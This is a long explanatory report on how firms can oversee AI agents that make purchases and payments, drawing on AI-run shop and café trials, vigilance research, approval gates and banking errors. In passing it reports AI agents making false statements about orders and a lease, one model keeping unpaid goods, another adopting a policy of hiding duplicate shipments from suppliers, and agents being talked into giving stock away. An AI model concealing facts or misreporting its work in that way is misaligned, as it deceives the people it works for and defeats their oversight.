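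It isn't entirely clear how much authority the agent has. Fortune (2026) describes Andon's businesses as having no human decision-makers, with a lead agent directing other agents that handle procurement, logistics and messages to customers. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post that the agent itself wrote thirteen days after the opening, mentions orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no human approved first, but an agent's own account is poor evidence of its authority. An SFGATE reporter who visited in September, and whom Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes, found that people still had to rubber-stamp its decisions. The arrangements may have changed between the post and the visit.

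The Star reported that the shop's agent could not stop ordering candles, and KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentioned large unnecessary orders. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, records that the agent made false statements about ordering products and signing a lease. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that in August the agent dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but somebody first had to remind it of a policy it had written.

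Staff do much of the correcting. The agent keeps mistaking an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to pick it up. The clerk sometimes ignores instructions that would leave the shop unattended. "It's almost like I'm running the store," he told *IEEE Spectrum* in an interview that Slashdot also quotes, though he also called the agent a decent manager.

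By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the agent's computing costs. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, which would explain most of the drop if the rent is paid from the same account. These figures may therefore not show that the agent purchased badly.

The Stockholm café has produced better evidence about purchases. It opened in mid-April with a budget of just over $21,000 and an agent named Mona, running on Google's Gemini. In the first week Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones, according to Andon's account, quoted in Willison (2026). *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) also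 lists 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. On some days Mona missed the deadline for ordering bread, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

The people who opened the boxes were the ones who noticed all this. One barista displayed the strangest purchases behind the counter as a "wall of shame" and complained that he could not use them for anything on the menu, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* Like the example firm's receiving clerk, he sees the goods only after the agent has paid.

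Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the agent kept over-ordering because old orders had dropped out of its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. A lasting record of past orders may not be enough to prevent such errors. In the benchmark, agents could look up their earlier purchases and still paid about half of the repeat charges.

After about a month the café had made a little over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, though much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Andon later separated those costs out. One of its founders said in a talk, summarised by AI Engineer (2026), that the café lost $6,000 under Gemini before fixed costs and paid suppliers $15,000. Andon attributed the loss to the agent over-ordering and being easy to fool. Results improved modestly after the company switched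 to a GPT model. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the agent's computing cost at least as much as the café took in.

Many new cafés lose money under human managers, and Andon ran no comparison. Andon also benefits from the publicity, since it now offers Pion, the platform its agents run on, to other companies. A bigger problem for drawing lessons about oversight is that reporters repeat mistakes that are funny and physically visible. If a wholesaler charged the café 5% too much for milk all summer, the error would leave nothing for reporters to see.

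### Why some wrong payments reach nobody

A silent failure is an error that raises no alarm and reaches nobody who would recognise it. Sorting these failures by why nobody sees them helps, because the reason determines what a firm has to change. Five reasons cover most cases, and the example firm's agent, which can spend up to $500 without asking, could fail silently for all five in one month.

Sometimes each payment is valid but the total is wrong. For example, a sensor reports that a warehouse is low on disposable gloves, so the agent buys a carton for $45. Delivery takes two weeks, and the sensor sends the same report every working day. By the time the first carton arrives, the agent has bought ten, for $450. A reviewer who checks any one of these orders finds a fair price, a real need and a known supplier, and can see the mistake only by looking at all ten together. At the café, the mistake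 became visible only after 3,000 gloves had arrived.

A payment can also be correct in every detail and buy nothing useful. Suppose the agent pays $180 for a report on warehouse rents in a town where the firm decided months ago not to expand. The invoice matches the order, the file arrives and the research budget covers it. A reviewer can't detect this waste from payment records. On one of the benchmark's research questions, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Luna each paid three quarters of a cent for the same hourly price data, but GLM's answer scored 87 out of 100 and GPT-6 Luna's scored zero.

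A budget report can look fine even when the spending loses money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents thought up and ran fifteen small online businesses, which made twelve sales and lost $2,742 in total. Each business started with $1,000 and ran for 77 hours, according to Faisal (2026), *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. All fifteen stayed well within budget, though three days is too short to judge a business. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business.

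Other errors stay hidden because the agent writes the report that people use to judge it. The example firm's agent pays $320 for eight cases of packing tape. Six arrive, but the monthly report lists eight as received because the agent took the number from the supplier's shipping email, so the finance manager sees no discrepancy. This can happen without any intent to deceive, though in simulations agents sometimes do conceal things. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model ran a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. GPT-6 Sol finished with $14,428 on average, the second-best result of any model, and kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. An owner who looked only at the final balance would not have seen either behavior.

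A second AI system that reads the agent's messages helps only partly. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that in many cases such an overseer cannot verify whether an agent is telling the truth. The company therefore uses another model to review old logs periodically, which finds problems after the money has been spent. A model may also miss the same errors as the agent, as Anthropic's AI manager did with the onion contract.

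Other errors are each too small for anyone to query, but the agent makes them everywhere. Suppose the example firm's contract with a supplier includes free delivery, but the agent misreads it and pays a $2.40 delivery fee on a $48 order. If it does this on 1,000 orders a month, the firm loses $2,400, almost as much as it loses to its usual 60 wrong payments. Ten human clerks would probably read the contract in slightly different ways, and one of them might ask about the fee. An agent is more likely to read it the same way each time. Two models showed this kind of consistency in the benchmark, where Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it met and Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

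Finally, the person who would object may never receive the item. In November the example firm's agent pays $35 for design software for an employee who left in August. The employee would have known at once that the subscription was pointless, but the receipts go to a closed mailbox. By contrast, the people who saw the café's eggs arrive knew there was no stove. Subscriptions, data and goods sent straight to a customer don't pass in front of people who would spot the mistake, so a firm should expect fewer complaints about them however well or badly the agent buys.

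An error in a single payment can go unnoticed for more than one reason. If the agent also files the unused subscription under "active staff", the firm may miss the error both because the record is wrong and because there is no employee to notice it. Fixing only one of these problems may still leave the firm paying.

### Turning a trial into an error rate

A firm needs to run a trial to find out how often its own agent makes errors. The example firm could pick 80 purchases at random from last year's records and have the agent handle them again without spending real money. It should decide beforehand what counts as an error, and take the results from its own records instead of the agent's summary. The people who used those purchases should help judge the results, since some errors don't appear in the paperwork.

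Suppose the agent gets one purchase wrong. The measured error rate is 1 in 80, or 1.25%. The true rate could be quite different, since one more mistake would have doubled the figure and one fewer would have made it zero. The usual textbook formula for a margin of error fails with so few mistakes: it gives a range from −1.2% to 3.7%, and no agent makes fewer than zero errors. Chen and colleagues use a better one, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. It finds all the true rates at which the observed result would not be surprising. With p for the measured rate, n for the number of purchases and z = 1.96 for a 95% range:

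middle = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = (0.0125 + 0.0240) ÷ 1.048 = 3.5%

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 3.3%

Before rounding, the range for the failure rate is 0.2% to 6.7%. This matches the range of 93% to 100% that Chen and colleagues give for the pass rate of the three best models, which was 79 in 80.

For a firm that makes 12,000 payments a month, this range means between 27 and 810 wrong payments a month, or between about $1,300 and $40,000 at the average payment of $50. The example firm's true figure of 60 falls inside the range, but the trial result is also consistent with 600.

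A larger trial narrows the range of likely error rates. If the agent handles 600 purchases without a mistake, the firm can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.5%, because an agent with exactly that rate would have only about a 5% chance of doing the same. Marking the results takes work, but a firm that has kept its old invoices already has most of the material.

The formula assumes that the purchases resemble the agent's future work and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely, but neither assumption is quite true. An agent that misreads one supplier's contract will get every order from that supplier wrong. A trial with no orders from that supplier would miss the problem, and a trial with ten would count one misunderstanding ten times. The firm should therefore record the cause of each error as well as the number of errors. It should also repeat the trial when the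 model changes, because an update could increase errors as easily as reduce them. Fable 5.1 failed eight of the benchmark's payment tasks, and its successor failed one.

### A good average and a dishonest seller

A trial that uses last year's purchases can mislead because it tests the agent mostly on honest suppliers. Sonnet 5.5 failed 19 of 26 payment tasks (73%) in the group with dishonest sellers, but only 3 of the other 54 (5.6%). If one payment in a hundred went to a dishonest seller, the overall failure rate would rise only from 5.6% to 6.2%, which would be easy to miss in a monthly report.

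Someone who cheats the system successfully will also do it again, while honest mistakes stay roughly as common as they were. Suppose a supplier gets 20 orders a month from the example firm, at $50 each, and discovers that the firm's agent will pay a second invoice for the same order. The supplier can then bill every order twice and take an extra $1,000 a month, a third of what the firm loses to all its ordinary errors.

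GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks with dishonest sellers, but by Wilson's formula its failure rate could still be as high as 13%. The tasks also cover only the tricks that Chen and colleagues thought of, such as repeat charges, inflated quotes and sellers with names that resemble a trusted one, while people who want something from an agent try whatever works. Andon's safety report says that staff at the AI labs and technology companies where Andon had placed agents usually tried to trick each agent several times a day. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked one of Andon's vending machines into giving away its entire stock.

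The example firm should therefore measure the agent's error rate with hostile sellers separately, using invoices written to deceive the agent. If that rate is high, a low overall error rate does not justify letting the agent pay suppliers the firm has never dealt with.

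## Know what a person assigned to watch can and cannot do

Once a firm has some idea of its agent's error rate, it usually assigns someone to watch for errors. At the example firm, the obvious candidate is the accounts payable clerk, who noticed more purchasing errors than anyone else before the firm began using the agent. The clerk noticed them while matching documents and phoning suppliers, whereas an assigned watcher looks at a list on which nearly everything is correct. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, mostly with radar operators, pilots and baggage screeners, and have found that even capable and willing people do it badly.

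### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about people who run industrial plants. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they can't think how to automate. The operator usually still has to monitor the system and take over when it fails.

The company asks the operator to check a system that it installed because the system does the job better than the operator. If designers can specify a decision completely, a computer makes it faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check each step as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. And if the company bought the system because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is hard to say which decision to accept when the operator and the system disagree.

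This applies almost perfectly to advertising, where no person could recalculate a bid in the instant before an advert appears. It applies less well to invoices, because a clerk can still check a $50 invoice from start to finish, although this takes the time the agent was meant to save.

Taking over is also difficult, because people forget skills they don't use and an operator who only monitors gets no practice. In the plants Bainbridge described, manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who steps in during an emergency has no such preparation, although an emergency probably calls for more skill than an ordinary day. Like the bank manager in Zuboff's study, Bainbridge worried that later staff would never acquire the skills of people who had done the work by hand.

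One traditional way to keep operators alert was to make them write down instrument readings. Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A watcher who has to tick a box beside each payment can probably do so without noticing what the payment is.

### Attention over a long watch

Other people's experiments support Bainbridge's argument. The oldest of them began with a wartime problem. *Workload Transition*, a book from the US National Academies, describes Allied airmen who watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to pay attention, but they missed more and more blips as the watch went on.

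The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he built what became known as the clock test. A pointer moved around a blank dial in small steps, one a second. About twelve times in half an hour it jumped two steps at once, and the volunteer had to press a key. Volunteers did this for two hours. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and their performance changed little after that.

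If the example firm's watcher spends thirty seconds on each of the 12,000 monthly payments, the work takes 100 hours a month, or nearly five hours every working day. Bainbridge thought a person could concentrate for only half an hour on a screen where very little happens.

A payment list is easier to watch than the clock, because a payment stays on the screen while a double jump is over in a second. But a person can look at a payment for long enough and still not think about it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. As the title indicates, they attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

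### Misses rise as errors become rare

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They asked people to search pictures somewhat like the X-ray images that airport screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) describe that result and repeat the test with twenty young adults. Each person looked at 1,400 pictures of jumbled objects and pressed one key if they saw a tool, such as a hammer, and another if they didn't. Half of the participants could also press a third key to change their previous answer.

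| Share of pictures with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People who could correct their answers mostly did so, and how rare the tools were made no clear difference to how many they missed. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but had pressed the usual key too quickly. A watcher who clicks through a queue of payments could easily make the same mistake, so the software should provide a simple way to return to the last payment. Delaying the transfer would also help, because the watcher could then still cancel it.

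Haste is only part of the explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people can still tell them from other things about as well, but want stronger evidence before reporting one. A watcher might make a phone call about a slightly odd invoice in a week with many bad ones, but let the same invoice through after a month of good ones.

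People are most likely to miss the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. For the example firm, 0.15% is 18 payments a month. A kind of error that occurs less often than that is ultra-rare by this standard, even if errors overall are fairly common. For example, a thief's bank account might appear in place of a supplier's once or twice a year.

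### Trust in a machine that has been reliable

In the tests so far, people searched without help. A person who watches an agent also knows that the agent has usually been right.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions. The routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions for some people and switched between low and high reliability every ten minutes for others. After about twenty minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it had missed.

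However, when the same researchers removed the steering and fuel tasks, people were very good at noticing the routine's failures, and its reliability made no difference. This kind of complacency seems to occur only when other work competes for attention. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reached the same view in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They added that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

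A firm can therefore have problems whether its clerk reviews the agent's payments between other duties, in conditions like those of the flight simulator, or does nothing else all day, in conditions like those of Mackworth's clock. Having people take turns reviewing for half an hour without interruption would avoid the worst of both, but 100 hours of review a month would require 200 turns.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review also covered automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can make a person overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow the machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, but its strength appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether the person is accountable for the result.

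### Slower recovery

A watcher who notices an error still has to work out what is going on. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this with a navigation task in which people made choices with help from an expert system, which is software that applies rules supplied by specialists. When the system failed, people who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do. How much understanding people lost depended on how much control they had kept while the system worked. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from actively processing the information to passively receiving it.

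The follow-up experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) had 30 participants and compared several ways of dividing work between a person and a computer. People recovered less well from a failure when the computer had been carrying out the actions for them, as a spending agent does.

The example firm's agent spends $600,000 a month, or about $830 an hour if it works around the clock. If the watcher sees a strange charge and needs three hours to find out which orders are affected, the agent spends another $2,500 in the meantime. Some of that spending will be legitimate, so the watcher may hesitate to stop all of it.

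### People checking AI agents

Most of this research is decades old, and the machines it covered didn't produce explanations in fluent English. Recent studies of people who supervise AI agents have found similar problems, and in some cases the agents' explanations seem to have made them worse.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave twelve employees of a large technology company an agent that operates a web browser. The employees could edit the agent's plan, watch it work and take over the browser. Among the attempts that finished, one of nine pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten collections of a website's tuna recipes and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium.

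The failed pizza order is a small version of a payment error. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log recorded three items in the basket, and the participant read and believed it, but the basket contained only two.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried to design a better display. A flowchart of the agent's steps did worst of the three designs they compared. People who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying the agent had approached the task reasonably. The final version listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. With it, another twelve people found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but were hardly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. The sample was small, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, staff saying they feel surer of their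 decisions is not a good reason for a firm to buy a review screen.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a fault that made a check fail, or had a fault that passed every available check. People readily identified the faults that made a check fail. Though highly confident, they often missed the others because they ran general checks that could not have exposed the fault, or because they saw evidence of it and misread it. In a firm, a bounced payment is a visible failure, but batteries bought for the wrong scanner are easy to miss when the order, invoice and label all agree.

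People do no better when they know a question is hard. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports on 122 questions that researchers passed to people because an AI model had low confidence in its answers. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Seeing its top two answers helped people a good deal on the questions it got right but gave no meaningful gain on the ones it got wrong. People who saw its wrong answers adopted them more than half the time.

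None of these studies involved clerks reviewing invoices. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) is closer in subject because it copies the audit practice of having senior staff check juniors' work, but its reviewers are AI models. We can only infer from other tasks how many wrong payments a person would catch in a real agent's output.

### What a more accurate agent does to its watcher

Suppose the example firm replaces an agent that gets 5% of payments wrong with one that gets 0.5% wrong. At thirty seconds a payment, the watcher used to come across an error every ten minutes on average. Now the errors are an average of an hour and forty minutes apart, and the watcher is likely to miss a larger share of them.

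Fleck and Mitroff's figures allow a rough estimate of how much larger. Without corrections, misses rose from 19% to 31% as targets went from 10% of pictures to 2%, which is about 5 percentage points each time the rate halved. If the same pattern continues, the watcher misses 24% of errors at an error rate of 5%, and 41% at 0.5%. Continuing the line below 2% is a guess, though *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) also found that detection fell by a similar amount each time targets became rarer by the same factor. The number of errors that get through is then:

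missed errors = payments × error rate × miss rate

This is 12,000 × 0.05 × 0.24 = 144 with the first agent and 12,000 × 0.005 × 0.41 = 25 with the second. The table's last column divides the watcher's monthly cost, 100 hours at $30, by the number of errors caught.

| Error rate | Wrong payments | Share missed | Missed | Caught | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 24% | 144 | 456 | $7 |
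| 2% | 240 | 31% | 74 | 166 | $18 |
| 1% | 120 | 36% | 43 | 77 | $39 |
| 0.5% | 60 | 41% | 25 | 35 | $85 |

The watcher now misses a larger share of errors, but the firm is still much better off. The number of missed errors falls whenever the error rate shrinks by a larger factor than the miss rate grows. Here the error rate falls to a tenth of what it was, while the miss rate less than doubles. Even with no watcher, the better agent would leave 60 errors uncaught, fewer than the 144 the watcher missed before.

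The total could still rise if the watcher was extremely good to begin with. A watcher who missed only 5% of the first agent's errors would let 30 through. The second agent makes 60 errors, so more than 30 would get through if the watcher missed over half of them.

Larger errors are a more likely problem. The 144 missed errors cost $7,200 at $50 each. If the better agent no longer makes small errors but still makes large ones, its 25 missed errors cost more than that once they average above $288. An agent that handles ordinary invoices perfectly but still pays a forged one could easily reach that average.

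The watcher also costs $85 for each error caught, which is more than the average wrong payment. Abolishing the job would be reasonable if the only mistakes were $50 ones. But a watcher who reads everything also protects the firm against the occasional $20,000 mistake, and the table suggests that this protection has weakened as the agent has earned more trust.

A watcher may also choose to check less when told that errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. When the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, the model looked something up in all 40 reviews. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. Based on the times given in the prompt, the false figure saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of extra work later. A person might not respond so strongly, but a firm that tells its watcher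 the agent is 99.5% accurate should be fairly sure the figure is true.

### Reasons to expect better from real staff

Laboratory volunteers have little at stake, so studies of them may exaggerate how careless people are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers, who are paid by the task and so earn more by hurrying. In all four studies without the bias, experts did tasks from their own field. Some of the nine also tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker effects. An accounts payable clerk who has to explain a lost $5,000 is probably more like those experts.

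More time per item may also help. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers took under three seconds a picture, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and one large study of radiologists found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies that did find the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. A clerk with thirty seconds for each payment is closer to the radiologists, so the miss rates in the table may well be too high for a careful clerk.

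Immediate feedback made the problem worse in Caruso and colleagues' analysis. When targets are rare, nearly every answer is "nothing there", and being told each time that this was correct encourages people to keep giving it. Laboratory studies often give such feedback, but office workers seldom get it because nobody learns immediately that a payment was fine. Caruso and colleagues also found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean researchers left some weak results unpublished.

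### What has helped

Warnings don't seem to help much. Fleck and Mitroff told their volunteers that tools would be rare and that they should avoid answering automatically, but those without a correction key still missed 31% of the tools. Becker and colleagues list several other attempts that failed or gave mixed results.

| What researchers tried | What it achieved |
|---|---|
| Letting people correct their last answer | 10% of rare targets missed, against 31% without it |
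| Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback | More rare targets found |
| Having two people search | Fewer misses in some studies, no benefit in others |
| Making people wait before they answer | Did not remove the effect |
| Filming people as they searched | Better detection overall, but rare targets still lagged |
| Showing people which parts they had not looked at | No improvement |

The bursts of frequent targets have a cost, because people also raise more false alarms, as *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes. For payments, that means more phone calls to suppliers about invoices that were fine. (Planted errors work on a similar principle, though in Becker and colleagues' experiments they mainly helped people find targets that resembled the planted ones.)

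Rewards can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal, though rarity still affected the search more than reward did. The example firm could give its watcher more credit for catching one changed bank account than for catching ten wrong delivery fees, so that the credit at least reflects what the errors cost.

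Giving people a more active part is promising but easy to get wrong. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operator still made every decision and then had to check the computer's too. A watcher who has to rework each invoice before seeing what the agent did would have the same double workload 12,000 times a month.

Changing the question worked better in one experiment that Becker and colleagues describe. The researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. The effect of rarity disappeared, and people frequently picked the target when there was one. But when other researchers then asked people whether the item they had picked was a target, the misses returned.

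The example firm could use this method, though an airport couldn't, since it would have to open every bag. The firm might divide its 12,000 payments into 60 batches of 200 and have the watcher choose the most suspicious payment in each. Somebody would then check each chosen payment by phoning the supplier or looking at the goods. The watcher would not be asked whether the payment was wrong, because that second question brought the misses back. At ten minutes each, the checks would add ten hours and $300 a month, which the firm would recover if it caught six more errors of average size. If a batch contained two wrong payments, the firm would still miss one, and the watcher could only pick out errors that leave some trace in the payment list.

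## Choose which payments a person approves and which a second AI system checks

A clerk who reads all 12,000 of the example firm's monthly payments will miss many of the wrong ones. The firm may do better to hold a few payments at an approval gate for careful review. It then has to choose which payments to hold and whether a person or another AI system approves them. Makers of coding agents faced the same choice in 2026, because these agents ask permission before they run commands on a programmer's computer. They have published more evidence about approving commands than anyone has about approving payments.

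### One dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve commands one at a time. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, a classifier, a model that only decides whether to allow or block an action, answers in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that supported the change.

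A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved the command, which would not run in either case.

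The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode did equally well however long the session lasted.

Anthropic also counted how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
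|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A firm might hope to get the best of both by having a person approve whatever the classifier lets through. In this experiment that would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they seem to have been worst at the commands where the classifier most needed help. (Six cases are too few to be sure.)

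The experiment is a limited guide to payments. The testers had nothing to lose, and Anthropic was defending a change to its own product. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would also have caught 100% of the dangerous commands. The fall from 17% to 5% might partly reflect who the testers were, if those who clicked fastest also got through the most prompts. A clerk could do better than the testers because an invoice is easier to read than a computer command, or worse because a wrong payment usually looks less alarming than a clearly dangerous command.

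Anthropic also has some evidence from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### What too many requests do to an approver

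Programmers use the term "approval fatigue" for the decline in care over a long run of requests. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a human or AI reviewer is careless. Claude Code's users approve 97% of single prompts, but at the example firm, where one payment in 200 is wrong, a perfect approver would approve 99.5% of payments. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that OpenAI uses to approve or deny actions by its own coding agent. It approves around 99% of what it reviews, which could be excellent or terrible depending on what the coding agent asks for. A firm can learn how careful its approver is only by checking what happens to requests it knows are bad, as Anthropic's vendor did.

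Approvers also turn the requests off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A clerk who gets hundreds of payment requests a day will probably ask for something similar, such as automatic approval for every supplier the firm already knows. The firm would still have an approval step on paper, but no person would review payments to those suppliers.

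A clerk who spends 30 seconds on each request reaches the fiftieth after 25 minutes. If clerks tire as the testers did, someone who approves payments all morning spends most of it at the lowest detection rate.

### Two mistakes at Citigroup

Banks have more experience with approval gates than software companies do, and they have lost more money when the gates failed.

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the box for quantity instead of the box for value, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. This created an order for 58 million units of a share index, each worth about $7,684, or $444 billion in all.

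Before going on, the trader checked the value in a field that multiplies the quantity by the index price. The price feed was down that morning, so the software used −1 as the price. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen had the correct total.

A box then appeared with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the rest. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which no trader could override, and they stopped $248 billion of the order. A last box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

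Trading software began to sell the shares gradually. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the team covering for it was busy with clients who wanted to know why the market was falling. Eleven minutes after placing the order, the trader looked at a different screen showing the desk's overall position and saw a large negative number instead of a positive one. By the time the trader cancelled the order, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million. As with the $81 trillion credit two years later, the error was easier to see in a balance than in the transaction.

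Citigroup's other mistake got past all three people who had to approve the payment. In August 2020 the bank had to pass on $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Instead it paid off the loans, nearly $900 million, three years before they were due. The trial court found that all three approvers had misunderstood the payment software in the same way. They believed that filling in one field would keep the principal inside the bank, but they needed to fill in three.

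Some lenders refused to return the money, and in 2021 a federal court ruled that they could keep it. The mistake would have cost Citibank $500 million if that decision had stood, according to Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 2022.

Adding approvers would have done little to stop either payment. A second trader checking the same value field on 2 May would have seen the same reassuring number, and a fourth approver trained like the other three would probably have made the same mistake about the software. The approvers needed different information, such as the bank's expected balance after the payment.

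### Choosing 360 payments out of 12,000

Approving every payment at the example firm, at 30 seconds each, would take 100 hours and cost $3,000 a month, the same as watching them. If the firm instead holds 3% of payments for a person to approve and allows five minutes for each, the approver handles 360 requests a month, which takes 30 hours and costs $900. That is about 17 requests a working day, well under 50, and five minutes is long enough to phone someone.

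But 360 payments picked at random would include only about two of the 60 wrong ones. To recover the $900, the approver must stop 18 wrong payments of average size, or one in 20 requests. The firm therefore needs rules that find errors about ten times as often as random selection does. The table gives invented results for four such rules, counting each payment once.

| Payments the rule holds | Requests a month | Cost of approval | Wrong payments among them | Value of those |
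|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 or more | 120 | $300 | 2 | $1,300 |
| First payment to a supplier, or a changed bank account | 120 | $300 | 8 | $480 |
| $100 or more that the firm could not get back | 60 | $150 | 3 | $360 |
| The running total for one item or supplier is unusually high | 60 | $150 | 20 | $500 |
| Held by no rule | 0 | $0 | 27 | $360 |

Most companies start by having a person approve payments above a set amount, which protects them against the largest single losses. Here the threshold covers 43% of the money at risk and takes a third of the approver's time, but it misses 58 of the 60 errors. The $480 order for scanner batteries is paid without a person's approval, and so is the misread delivery fee, which costs the firm $2,400 a month. A dishonest supplier who learns about the threshold can send bills for $499 to stay below it.

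A new-payee rule holds payments to recipients the firm knows little about. It has to include existing suppliers whose bank details have changed, since a forged invoice often carries a familiar name. The rule is worth having for the one month when somebody impersonates a supplier and asks for $20,000, even though it looks like poor value in the table, where it costs $300 to cover errors worth $480.

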